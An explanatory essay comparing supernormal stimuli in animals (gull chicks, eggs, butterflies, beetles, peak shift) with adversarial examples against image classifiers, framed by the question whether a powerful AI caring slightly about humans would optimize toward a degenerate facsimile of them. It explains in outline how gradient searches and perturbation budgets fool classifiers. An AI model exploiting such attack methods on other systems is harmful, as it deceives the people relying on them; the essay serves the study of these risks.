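# Supernormal stimuli and human adversarial examples as tests of rich concepts

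## Concepts, detectors and what it means to maximize them

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated object that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object for which the response evolved. Herring gull chicks, which beg by pecking at a parent's bill, peck more at a red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of the parent's head. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to cause a classifier, human or machine, to make a mistake. In a well-known case, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda makes image-recognition software label it a gibbon. The first idea comes from the study of animal behaviour and the second from computer science, but both bear on the same question. If something searched through all possible objects for whatever best fits a creature's idea of "egg", "food" or "person", would it find a good egg, good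 food or a real person, or would it find something that nobody who knew the facts would accept?

The question came up for AI because a system trained on human writing might end up caring slightly about people, and a powerful system would then look for whatever best fits its own concept of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, that very few ways of caring a little about humanity would turn out well for actual people. In comments on an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he would not count an optimized facsimile of humanity as survival.

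### Detectors and rich concepts

A shopper picking apples out of a crate in a hurry, going by redness and shine, is using a detector, a process that scores how well sensory input fits a category based on appearance alone. The score can be a number, as in a fruit-sorting machine, or the strength of a response, such as how strongly the shopper is drawn to pick a given apple.

The maximum is the case with the highest score, and it depends a good deal on which cases are considered. Among the contents of the crate, the maximum is a real apple, very likely a ripe one. If we consider everything that could sit in a crate, the maximum is probably a wax ornament painted a deeper red than any real apple. The ornament is a degenerate maximum, a case that gets the highest score although someone with full knowledge would call it a poor example of the category, or no example at all.

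The shopper knows more about apples than how they look, of course. They grow on trees, they have seeds, they rot, people eat them. A rich concept is one that she applies with this sort of knowledge, of causes, history and function, as well as appearance. Once she knows that the ornament is wax, it does very badly as an apple by her rich concept, however red it is. (A real apple of unusual size and colour is a different matter. It may outscore the rest of the crate simply because it is a very good apple, so a strong response to something exaggerated does not by itself reveal a degenerate maximum.)

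The distinction has a basis in the psychology of concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that, on the prototype theory, a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties the concept encodes. This accounts for why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them as fruit more quickly. But the theory works best for fast, unreflective judgements. The standard evidence that concepts involve more than this comes from a 1989 study by the psychologist Frank Keil, described in the textbook chapter *5.4 Knowledge*. Keil told adults and children about a raccoon that someone had dyed black, with a white stripe down the middle, and fitted with a sac of foul-smelling stuff under the tail. He showed them a picture of a skunk, said the animal now looked like this, and asked what it was. Adults and children over four said it was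 still a raccoon.

One popular explanation is that people hold something like a small theory of each kind of thing, in which hidden causes matter more than surface features. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers have mostly stopped choosing between prototypes, remembered examples and theories, and accept that people use all three at different times, even for the same subject. For example, a shopper who relies on looks when she has two seconds to choose will use what she knows if she has two minutes. So it would be a mistake to treat the detector and the rich concept as two separate parts of the mind.

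Keil's result is also narrower than it may appear, because his subjects heard the animal's whole history before they answered. A person who met the altered raccoon in the woods would not know that history. Keil also thought up one misleading case by hand, whereas the opening question concerns a search through millions of cases for the one most likely to win people over.

If the shopper's concept of an apple is just her way of sorting apples, then the wax ornament is the best possible apple rather than an error, and the idea of a degenerate maximum may be confused. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests a reply by distinguishing what a concept refers to from the information a thinker uses to sort things under it. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is still thinking about arthritis, but is wrong about it. Likewise, the shopper's concept refers to apples even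 when her method of identifying them picks out wax. The highest-scoring case can be an error only if there is some gap of this kind between the concept's reference and the sorting method.

### Three tests that come apart

The claim that a creature's concepts "break" under optimization can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for one to argue for another.

The maximum test checks whether the highest-scoring of all possible inputs lies away from real cases. Supernormal stimuli are the main evidence. No experimenter can try every possible egg, but a single artificial egg that outscored every natural one would be enough to show that the highest-scoring egg is not natural. It would not show which egg scores highest or how strange that egg looks. An artificial egg that beats one ordinary egg shows less, because some unusual natural egg might have beaten both.

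The small-change test starts from a real case and asks whether a slight alteration flips the answer. Altered images speak to this.

The considered-judgement test asks whether the subject still accepts the answer after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. The evidence has to come from what people conclude on reflection, so neither a gull's pecking nor a glimpse of an altered photograph can settle it. Acceptance also differs from attraction. The shopper may still find the ornament the prettiest thing in the crate while knowing that it is wax, in which case her judgement passes this test even though her eye failed the maximum test.

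A detector can do well on one test and badly on another. The shopper passes the small-change test because a speck of dust wouldn't stop her from recognizing a real apple, but she still rates the ornament above every apple in the crate. A checkout scanner could read an apple with a sticker on it as a tomato, even though nothing scores higher as an apple than a good apple does. So evidence that a small alteration can bias a viewer is not yet evidence that the image best fitting the viewer's concept would be grotesque.

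Research on machines already separates the first two. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone distinguish "fooling" images, which are otherwise meaningless patterns that a machine classifies as familiar objects, from "perturbed" images, which are real pictures with slight changes. The classic fooling images come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for pictures that would get the highest possible scores from the image-recognition networks of the day. They found patterns that people could not recognize but that the networks classified as particular familiar objects with at least 99.6% certainty. This is a very clear example of a degenerate maximum, but researchers disagree about how far it applies to later systems, most vividly in a dispute over what the most face-like possible image would look like.

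The patterns are less arbitrary than they seem. Zhou and Firestone showed 48 such images to 200 people, each with the machine's label and a random label from the set, and asked which one the machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Another version asked "What is this?" and offered all 48 labels, and 90% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. A golden blob does look a bit like a bagel, but a person who picks "bagel" because she has to pick something has not accepted that the blob is a bagel. These results are therefore evidence about resemblance and don't bear on the considered-judgement test.

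### How a search fools an image classifier

The image classifiers in these studies are deep neural networks. Such a network takes in a picture as a long list of pixel brightness values and outputs a score for each category it covers. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes what lies between input and output as a very large collection of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights, over a huge number of labelled pictures, until the scores tend to match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for what a cat looks like. AlexNet, the network that made the method famous in 2012, learned from 1.2 million images. When it then sorted 50,000 new images into 1,000 classes, the right answer was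 missing from its five highest-scoring classes 16.4% of the time.

Such a network is a detector in the strict sense, because its only input is pixels. It may not rely on the same parts of an object's appearance as a person does. Wichmann and Geirhos describe pictures that combine the outline of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People nearly always answer "cat", but networks trained on the standard image collection tended to follow the texture and answer "elephant".

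A gradient search relies on the network's scores changing smoothly as the picture changes. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by researchers at OpenAI, gives the example of a picture of an aeroplane that the network rates 99.9% aeroplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture makes a tiny change to those percentages. The attacker works out which small changes across the picture would raise the cat score, then makes them. Repeating this step, many times if necessary, can lead the network to classify the picture as a cat while a person still sees an aeroplane.

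If the picture can change by any amount, this becomes a search for the maximum, which can start from random noise or a photograph. Limiting the change turns it into the small-change test. The limit, called the perturbation budget, commonly caps either the change to each pixel or the total distance between the original and changed pictures. That distance is typically the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

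The choice of distance measure matters. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. One image of a 4 lies at a total distance of 2.83 from an image of a 9. Adding random noise to the same 4, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, moves it a total distance of 4.8, yet it is still a 4. A limit on total distance that allowed this noise would therefore also allow an attacker to turn the 4 into the 9. A limit of 0.3 per pixel allows the noise but prevents the attacker from producing the 9, because drawing or erasing a stroke takes large changes in a few places.

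The example also shows that the budget is meant to keep the original labels correct. Researchers need the right answers to score a classifier on altered pictures, and asking people to label every altered picture is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to turn one kind of object into another, the old label still holds. Ideally, the budget would be as large as it could be while keeping the old labels correct. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that researchers keep changes small so that nobody will notice them.

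### What counts as a mistake

"Adversarial example" has no agreed definition, which explains some of the disagreement about whether humans are subject to them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, adopt the definition from the OpenAI post: inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. They point out that the attacker's changes can be visible. If they had to be invisible, humans could have no adversarial examples by definition, since a person can see any change that alters what they see. They also reject defining an adversarial example as an input on which the machine and a human disagree, because humans could then never be wrong. Yet whether a number is prime has a correct answer, which people in a hurry often miss.

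On this broad reading, the idea is not specific to neural networks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) counts camouflage and disguise as ways of deceiving human classifiers, and treats the whole subject as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes for it. Goodfellow counts one example that involved no calculation, his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model labelled it "material". His family were not sure it was an apple, but could tell it was fruit.

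Wichmann and Geirhos set a much stricter standard, under which a tiny change must make people see an arbitrary picture, such as one of bananas, as a pre-specified other thing, such as a crocodile. A standard network will make this error when no pixel moves by more than 1% of its range. They conjecture that no change of that size would ever make a person see a crocodile, but grant that the answer is, strictly speaking, unknown. They don't count hard pictures, ambiguous pictures or visual illusions as adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues allowed each pixel to move by 32 steps on a 255-step scale, about 12.5%, and looked for a much weaker effect. Both groups could be right, because people might be swayed slightly by the larger changes and still never mistake bananas for a crocodile under the smaller ones.

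Deciding whether someone has misclassified an altered picture requires knowing its true class. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people gave the original picture and assume that their changes were too small to alter the true class, which they check against what a viewer sees with no time limit. This is reasonable when the people being tested have a fraction of a second, but it cannot work when they have no time limit, because their own judgement is then the standard. Elsayed and colleagues say that anyone who hopes to fool such viewers will need a better source of truth than human visual labelling.

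For the considered-judgement test, the better source has to be facts about the object itself. We can cut the ornament open and find wax, and we can find out whether a bird laid the egg and whether it will hatch. To decide whether something is a person, we can also appeal to facts, although people disagree about which ones matter. The standard is much harder to find for a concept like "beautiful", because it isn't obvious what a fully informed judge would know that a dazzled one doesn't.

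## Experiments in which animals prefer exaggerated stimuli

In animal experiments, it is usually easy to tell whether a response was the right one. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. Pecking at a painted knitting needle produces no food. If chicks peck more at the needle than at the bill, they are responding more strongly to a bad case than to a good one, and we can establish this without knowing what they think or perceive.

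### The rod with three white bands

In the classic study, published in 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. Heads with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than normal ones. A long, thin, red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip drew the most.

Tinbergen and Perdeck didn't test this difference statistically, but *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did, in a closely related species. The 31 chicks were about a day old on average, had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. Each chick saw three objects in random order: a rod 3 mm thick, a flat card head in profile with a bill and spot of natural size, and a card head as seen from below. In 30 seconds the rod drew 21.7 pecks on average, about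 27% more than the profile's 17.1.

The view from below tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's idea that a chick crouching in the nest might first see its parent's bill from underneath, where the red spot looks long and thin. If so, the rod would be a fairly accurate picture of a bill rather than an exaggerated one. But the view from below drew only 16.2 pecks, no better than the profile.

The rod's advantage over the card head varied a good deal between experiments. In one with another 22 chicks, the rod drew 20.9 pecks per 30 seconds and the card head 10.4. In the next, with a further 22 chicks, the rod drew 22.0 and the card head 20.1, a difference that could easily be chance. In these two experiments Ross-Smith also tested card heads with some of the rod's four features. She added one feature at a time in the first experiment and three at a time in the second.

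| Feature of the rod | Head with only this feature added | Head with every feature except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Three white stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Double length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |

Stripes mattered most in both experiments, and red came second. Making the bill longer or thinner did almost nothing by itself. The four separate gains over the plain head add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's lead of 10.5. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, had already described this pattern as heterogeneous summation. Different features contribute to a single total, and the strength of the response depends on that total rather than on which features supply it. His example was the grayling butterfly, whose males chase a passing female more readily if she is dark, fluttering and close. Painting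 a white, gliding model dark increased the males' response as much as making it flutter did.

The second column is harder to interpret. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks reach a ceiling once a model has enough of the rod's features. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the plain card head, which had none of those features, drew 20.1 pecks in the same experiment. Perhaps this batch of chicks was keener to peck.

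Exaggeration also stops increasing the response at some point. Among rods between 1 and 12 mm thick, those of 3 and 4.5 mm drew the most pecks, 18.6 each, compared with 13.3 for the thinnest and 15.7 for the thickest.

The rod is good evidence that the response can favour something no parent resembles, but weaker evidence that an artificial object can outscore every natural one, which is what the maximum test requires. The rod beat a card copy of a fairly ordinary head, which is easier to beat than the most attractive real parent. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, a study that used a dummy head, reports that chicks pecked more when the spot was larger, within the range of sizes found in real parents. A parent with an unusually large spot might therefore close some of the gap, and a live parent also moves and calls.

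### Correcting the record

Published accounts of a related experiment, on the colour of the spot, are inaccurate. Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with a yellow bill and a patch that varied in colour and position. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although people often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed this result to having shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures. He also came to describe an experiment he never carried out, in which every head appeared equally often.

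Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, traced these changes in his essay *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*. He compared the later accounts with a summary of the earliest data that Leiden still holds, and found that they increasingly departed from it. He also considered whether Tinbergen's expectations had influenced the later accounts. In a blog post, Machteld, who earned a doctorate under ten Cate, suspects that the original data sheets survived because the university, to save money, moved drawers from Tinbergen's old office into a new building.

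Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran the experiment twice with replicas of the original heads. When they showed the red-patched head more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had done, it was not the favourite, because the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately. When they showed all the heads equally often, the chicks preferred the red-patched head, and the order of the others did not change. Tinbergen was therefore right about the preference for red and about what had distorted his data, but he overstated how clearly his own experiment had shown that preference.

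The replication also shows that a model's peck count depends partly on what the chicks have already seen, because they tire of a model they have seen too often. Ross-Smith noticed something similar even though her chicks saw each kind of model only once. They pecked less at whichever model came third than at the one that came first.

None of this undermines the result with the rod, which came from a different experiment. Ross-Smith's chicks preferred the rod too. It is less clear how widespread the preference for an exaggerated bill is among gulls. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, reports tests in a North Carolina colony, where he held flat cardboard heads in front of chicks for a minute each. One head had a very long, thin bill, because Tinbergen and Perdeck had found that such a bill beat the normal one. It drew 20.7 pecks, against 26.8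 for the normal bill. With only nine chicks, the difference could be chance, but the chicks showed no sign of preferring the exaggerated bill.

Laughing gull chicks also seemed to care more about the rest of the head than the herring gull chicks in the 1950 study, which had pecked just as much when the head was missing. A complete head drew 19.2 pecks, a bill without a head 7.1 and a head without a bill 1.1. In another of Hailman's series, a detailed portrait of a laughing gull drew the most pecks, 23.3, while equally detailed portraits of a herring gull and a ring-billed gull drew 5.9 and 4.3. The chicks appeared frightened of a portrait with white "food" in its bill and often tried to hide from it.

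These contrasts may not be real differences between species. Hailman warned that the studies had used different methods and chicks of different ages. His own chicks came from their nests and ranged from newly hatched to nearly ready to fly, so many of them knew what a parent looked like. Ross-Smith cites later work by Hailman that did find supernormal pecking in laughing gulls.

Animals can also prefer a stimulus that differs from the usual one but still occurs in nature. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that tern chicks pecked more at a bill with a black tip, which their parents have in winter, than at a plain red bill, which their parents have in the breeding season.

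### Eggs, butterflies and beetles

With eggs, the preferred object can be much more extreme. Psych Web's *Konrad Lorenz*, a page of an online textbook, describes an experiment by Lorenz, an Austrian biologist who worked with Tinbergen. He put a model egg the size of a football beside a bird's nest, and the bird tried to retrieve it with the movement it would use for a normal egg. When a normal egg lay next to the giant one, the bird kept struggling with the giant one and neglected its own.

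Markings can be exaggerated as well as size. In her article *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett describes birds that lay small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. She gives no counts, so her examples show that the preference exists but not how strong it is. Ross-Smith's review lists herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese among the birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes or colours.

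Tinbergen found that colour made little difference to whether herring gulls would sit on an egg. If the shape was right, they sat on blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily. Red was the only exception, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later extended this work. He decorated about two hundred fake eggs, made others that were square, glass or gigantic, and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling.

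The giant egg fits the definition of a degenerate maximum better than the gull's rod does. No bird could have laid it, it can't hatch, and birds preferred it to a real egg beside it. Still, they might have preferred an unusually large natural egg to the giant one.

The silver-washed fritillary is a large butterfly, and the pattern on a female's wings flashes as she flies. In experiments published in 1958, Magnus found that males responded more strongly when the flashing was faster than a female's. Barrett describes his model as a rotating cylinder about the size of a butterfly, with horizontal brown stripes, that aroused males more than a live female did. The cylinder has no wings, head or legs, but it reproduces the flashing, and an experimenter can make it flash faster than a female does.

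This case also shows that an exaggerated stimulus doesn't have to be a bigger or brighter version of the whole natural object. The cylinder exaggerates one feature of a butterfly and otherwise barely resembles one.

The best-known supernormal stimulus in the wild is a beer bottle, which nobody designed for that purpose. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were at Dongara in Western Australia in September 1981, when male jewel beetles were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Two males landed on a 375 ml beer bottle and tried to mate with it. Gwynne and Rentz looked around and found two more males doing the same with other bottles.

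This can harm the male as well as waste his time. National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* reports that ants may attack him while he is on the bottle and bite his exposed genitals. An experimenter can take a football-sized egg away from a bird, but the beetle has no one to remove the bottle, so he continues unless something else makes him stop.

The beetles, however, are weaker evidence of a preference than the butterflies. A handful of males on bottles shows that a bottle is enough to set off mating, but not that a male would pass over a female to reach one, because the males weren't choosing between the two. The bottles are more useful for showing that a response can go badly wrong with objects nobody designed to exploit it.

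Other animals can exploit such responses too. Ross-Smith's review gives the common cuckoo as a natural example. The chick's big, colourful mouth and intense begging calls stimulate its foster parents more than their own chicks do, although she notes one study with contrary evidence.

### What experience changes

Newly hatched gulls peck at many kinds of objects. In the 1930s, according to Tinbergen's 1948 review, the German biologist Goethe offered chicks two stuffed herring gull heads, one with its natural red patch and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Two chicks fresh from the nest pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and the red rubber soles of shoes. Ross-Smith found that a wide range of objects triggered pecking in inexperienced chicks, and that they quickly adjusted with experience. She suggests that this flexibility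 helps them learn what their parents, surroundings and various foods look like while they compete with their siblings.

Upbringing also affects how chicks beg. In the study of spot size, researchers moved young between nests to separate what chicks inherited from what they had learned. Chicks that grew up with a large-spotted mother pecked more.

Ross-Smith's data suggest that the rod's appeal lasts beyond the first hours after hatching. Among her incubator chicks, which were all under two days old and had no parents to learn from, pecking at the rod rose more steeply with age than pecking at the heads did. Stripes still appealed to chicks that had spent some time in the nest. She gave ten of these chicks a choice between two red strips of card, one plain and one with three white stripes. When the stripes were 3 mm wide, the chicks pecked the striped card 16.3 times on average and the plain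 one 1.4 times. Neither card looked like a parent, so we can't tell from this test whether a chick fed by its parents for several days would still choose a striped rod over a familiar face.

Tinbergen describes work from 1940 by Seitz on a small cichlid fish. A male that Seitz had raised alone would court very simple models, such as a silvery ball. Males that had grown up among other fish never courted any of Seitz's models, however accurately they imitated a female. Yet the isolated male and the normal males fought under exactly the same conditions, and even a crude dummy would provoke them if it was flat-sided, shiny and spotted. Experience had therefore made the males more selective in courtship without changing what they would fight.

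Familiarity with a particular individual can also override an animal's response to a feature. In the shell parakeet, the patch of skin above the bill is blue in males and brown in females. Males attack a strange female if someone has painted her patch blue. But a bird recognizes its own painted mate as soon as it hears the mate's voice.

These results fit a change in how biologists think about instinct. Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, says that critics faulted Tinbergen's early theory for assuming that behaviour was innate, and that he largely conceded the point. However, learning doesn't reliably prevent a preference for exaggerated stimuli, because training an animal to tell two stimuli apart can shift its strongest response beyond the rewarded stimulus, an effect known as peak shift.

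### Whether the animal has made a mistake

Saying that the chick takes the rod for a bill, or that the beetle takes the bottle for a female, assumes that the animal has some notion of a bill or a female beyond whatever triggers its response. Tinbergen doubted that animals use such notions in responses of this kind. In his account, a bird reacts to the feature and not to the individual that carries it. A robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, which has a brown breast, even though the stuffed bird looks much more like a robin to a person.

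One reason to agree with him is that different responses to the same object can contradict each other. Tinbergen gave a herring gull a wooden egg of normal size and shape but intensely red. The gull started to sit on it, stopped to peck at it, then started to sit again. The shape prompted it to sit, and the colour prompted it to peck. If the gull managed to sit, it settled, because it now felt the egg and no longer responded to the colour. Lorenz observed that a mother duck might run to help a chick of another species when she heard its distress call, and then kill it when she saw its markings. If she had been applying a single idea of "duckling", she would have either helped the chick or attacked it, but not both.

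Ross-Smith reports that Conover and Miller, in 1981, heard gull chicks peep at model heads but stay fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that chicks perceive the rod as food rather than as a parent's bill. Young gulls eat worms, insect larvae and small fish, which may be long, reddish and ringed. Ross-Smith found some support for their conclusion in the food her chicks chose, though she couldn't rule out that the rod's appeal is an accident of the nervous system.

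If Conover and Miller are right, the most famous supernormal stimulus is more like a very convincing worm than an exaggerated bill, and preferring it isn't a misjudgement about parents. The rod is still a poor example of food, because it is inedible. But we can't call an object a degenerate maximum until we know which category the animal's response is supposed to track, and we can't learn that from pecking alone.

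Herring gull chicks also prefer red when they are not feeding. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson (1970) let chicks walk towards either of two lit panels in a small arena. In the first experiment, the chicks approached red rather than green in 69% to 81% of trials, depending on how bright the red was. The preference puzzled Delius and Thompson because the parent's red spot is hard to see from a distance. A chick that is drawn to red in general may peck at a red rod without seeing it as any particular object.

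Tinbergen also warned against reading too much into a response, because a strongly motivated animal will accept almost anything with the minimum of right features. A captive robin once mated with a dead companion, but that doesn't prove that robins can't tell a corpse from a willing female. This explanation is reasonable for the robin and may apply to the beetles. It doesn't explain the response to the giant egg, because the bird had a choice. A bird that consistently goes to the larger egg can tell the two apart but ranks them wrongly.

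The case for calling an animal's response a mistake is stronger when the animal behaves as it would with the real thing. Tinbergen describes male sticklebacks so swollen from overfeeding that other males courted them as though they were females full of eggs. The human observers were fooled too, and they were clearly mistaken, because their concept of a female stickleback included laying eggs and they could find out that these fish would never lay any. A courting male might eventually give up on such a partner, but that alone wouldn't show whether he had discovered his error or just lost interest.

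## Why the strongest response can lie outside the natural range

Selection and learning directly shape an animal's responses only to things that it or its ancestors have encountered. Its response to anything else, such as an egg the size of a football, depends on how its nervous system extends its reactions from familiar cases to new ones, which psychologists call generalization. If a bird's response to egg size keeps rising past the largest natural egg, the bird will prefer an artificial egg to any natural one. How strange the preferred egg looks depends on how the response changes beyond the familiar range, and on whether following it has ever harmed the animal.

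### A peak that moves a short way

The standard experiments used pigeons pecking at a lit key. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018), in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, describe the first, in which Guttman and Kalish gave pigeons food for pecking at light of one wavelength. The birds later pecked most at that wavelength, and pecked less the further a light was from it in either direction. Hanson then added a second light that never brought food. His pigeons got food for pecking at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but in the test they pecked most at a light that had never brought them food, on the far side of 550 from the unrewarded one. This displacement is called peak shift. In Hanson's 1959 data, which Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduce in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, the peak moved further from 550 when the unrewarded light was closer to it.

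Kenneth Spence, an American psychologist, published an explanation in 1937, two decades before anyone reported the effect. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weaker for stimuli less like it. Lack of reward builds up a tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the animal's response is the first tendency minus the second.

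Researchers can measure the two curves separately. A textbook chapter by the psychologist John Staddon describes two groups of pigeons. The first group got food for pecking at a key with a vertical line on it and none for pecking at a blank key, and the second group had the opposite training. When researchers tilted the line by various amounts, the first group pecked most when it was vertical. The second group pecked least when it was vertical and more as it tilted, but their curve was shallower than the first group's.

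To see what Spence's model predicts, put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and make the holding-back curve half as high as the other:

R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

One unit of x is the standard deviation of each bell curve, a measure of its width.

| Position x | −1 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response R(x) | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

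The strongest response is at about 0.29 and is only 6% above the response to the rewarded stimulus. The peak moves because the first curve is flat at its top. Just to the right of 0, that curve barely drops, while the tendency to hold back drops noticeably. Further out, the first curve falls more steeply and the response falls too. The shift shrinks to 0.11 when the unrewarded stimulus is moved to −2 and nearly vanishes at −3. Hanson found the same pattern.

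If the two curves are equally wide and the holding-back curve is no higher than the other, the peak always stays within one unit of the rewarded stimulus, because beyond that point the other curve falls faster than the holding-back curve. But the gain in response can be larger than in the example. Weiss and colleagues (1992), in *Generalization peak shift for autoshaped and operant key pecks*, gave some pigeons food after the training light whether or not they pecked. These birds' peak rates were 33% to 80% above their rates at the training light. Raising the holding-back curve in the formula from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a gain of about 30%, but the peak still moves only to 0.50. So a strong preference for an exaggerated stimulus doesn't mean that the stimulus is very exaggerated.

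Spence's model also predicts a mirror image of peak shift, in which the weakest response lies beyond the unrewarded stimulus. This is hard to detect when pigeons have almost stopped pecking at the unrewarded light. In 1965, Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding six pigeons for pecking at 19 wavelengths from 510 to 600 nanometres. He then rewarded only one of two neighbouring wavelengths, 550 and 560, and the weakest response fell beyond the unrewarded one.

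Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. Young zebra finches learn what each sex looks like from their parents, and Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a study in which males preferred beaks that differed in colour from their father's even more than their mother's did. They also suggest that a bird's nest can act as the unrewarded stimulus. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles on brown-grey sand or gravel, but in a 1937 experiment they preferred white dummies with black speckles. The dummies exaggerate the differences between an egg and the ground around it. Ghirlanda and Enquist call this explanation provisional because the experimenters didn't test other dummies, such as a plain egg close to the colour of the nest.

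### Responses that keep rising

Bell curves like Spence's cannot explain responses to intensity. In a 1975 experiment, rats learned to respond to a noise of either 78 or 87 decibels and not to the other. Their responses rose steadily as the noise got louder if the louder noise had been rewarded, and as it got quieter if the quieter one had been.

Ghirlanda and Enquist explain the difference by starting from the sense organs. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate the overlap between two stimuli, they multiply the two activations for each cell and add up the results. They rank a new stimulus by its overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one.

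A simple example is a hypothetical eye with two receptors. A rewarded light activates both at 0.4, and a dimmer, unrewarded light activates both at 0.2. A new light that activates both at level a then has an index of 0.8a − 0.4a, or 0.4a. The index is 0.08 for the unrewarded light, 0.16 for the rewarded one and 0.40 for a light that activates both receptors to their maximum. The index gives only the order of preference, not the number of pecks, and in that order a brighter light always ranks higher, up to the most that the eye can register.

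A change of wavelength, by contrast, raises the activity of some receptors and lowers that of others, so the total stays about the same. If the wavelength changes enough, the new pattern no longer overlaps much with the rewarded one, and the response drops.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, find the same two shapes of response curve across insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans, for both learned and inherited responses. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. When a change increases or decreases the amount, the response often keeps rising and can become considerably stronger than any response to a familiar stimulus. They find no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal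 stimulation, which would make the two terms names for one phenomenon from different research traditions.

Responses don't always keep increasing as a stimulus becomes more extreme. Twelve pigeons learned to peck at one brightness of light and not at another. Of the six birds tested with only three values beyond the rewarded one, two pecked most at the most extreme value. All six birds tested with a wider range pecked most at a value within it. Gulls choosing between grey dummy eggs consistently took the lighter one, but they didn't reliably prefer a white egg. A response that is still rising at the last value tested may therefore fall at more extreme values, although its peak could still lie well beyond anything in nature.

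If the response follows the worked example, a more powerful search finds the same mild exaggeration at 0.29, only faster. If the response keeps rising with size, a searcher who can build bigger objects will keep getting higher scores. The maximum is then limited only by what can exist or what the senses can register, so it depends more on the builder's resources than on the natural object. This second case is worse, and an experimenter who tests only mild exaggerations can't tell it from the first, because both responses rise just past the familiar stimulus.

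Lee and colleagues found that people can produce both peaked and open-ended responses in a single experiment. Their subjects saw colours between green and blue, one of which predicted an outcome 75% of the time while a similar colour never did. In one experiment the subjects judged causes, and in the other the outcome was an electric shock. The average response showed peak shift both times, but grouping people by the rule they said they had used revealed two other patterns. Some people had gone by similarity to the colour that predicted the outcome, and their responses peaked there. Others had inferred a rule such as "the bluer the colour, the likelier the outcome", and their responses rose towards the end of the range. A mild average shift can therefore hide some people with no shift at all and others who respond most strongly to the most extreme case on offer. The second group could put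 their rule into words, so an open-ended response doesn't require a primitive sense organ.

### What selection leaves alone

An untrained gull chick has had no training in which a similar stimulus went unrewarded. To explain such cases, Staddon (1975) proposed in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that exaggerated forms were absent from the species' past, or harmless when they did occur, so nothing selected against responding to them.

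Suppose a bird decides what to roll into its nest by size. Its ancestors lost time on pebbles and on undersized eggs that never hatched, and those that ignored small objects left more young. None of them lost time on an egg the size of a football. Selection would then have produced a response that is low for small objects and high for eggs of normal size, but left the response to larger objects unconstrained. The pebbles correspond to the unrewarded stimulus, and generations of birds correspond to training sessions.

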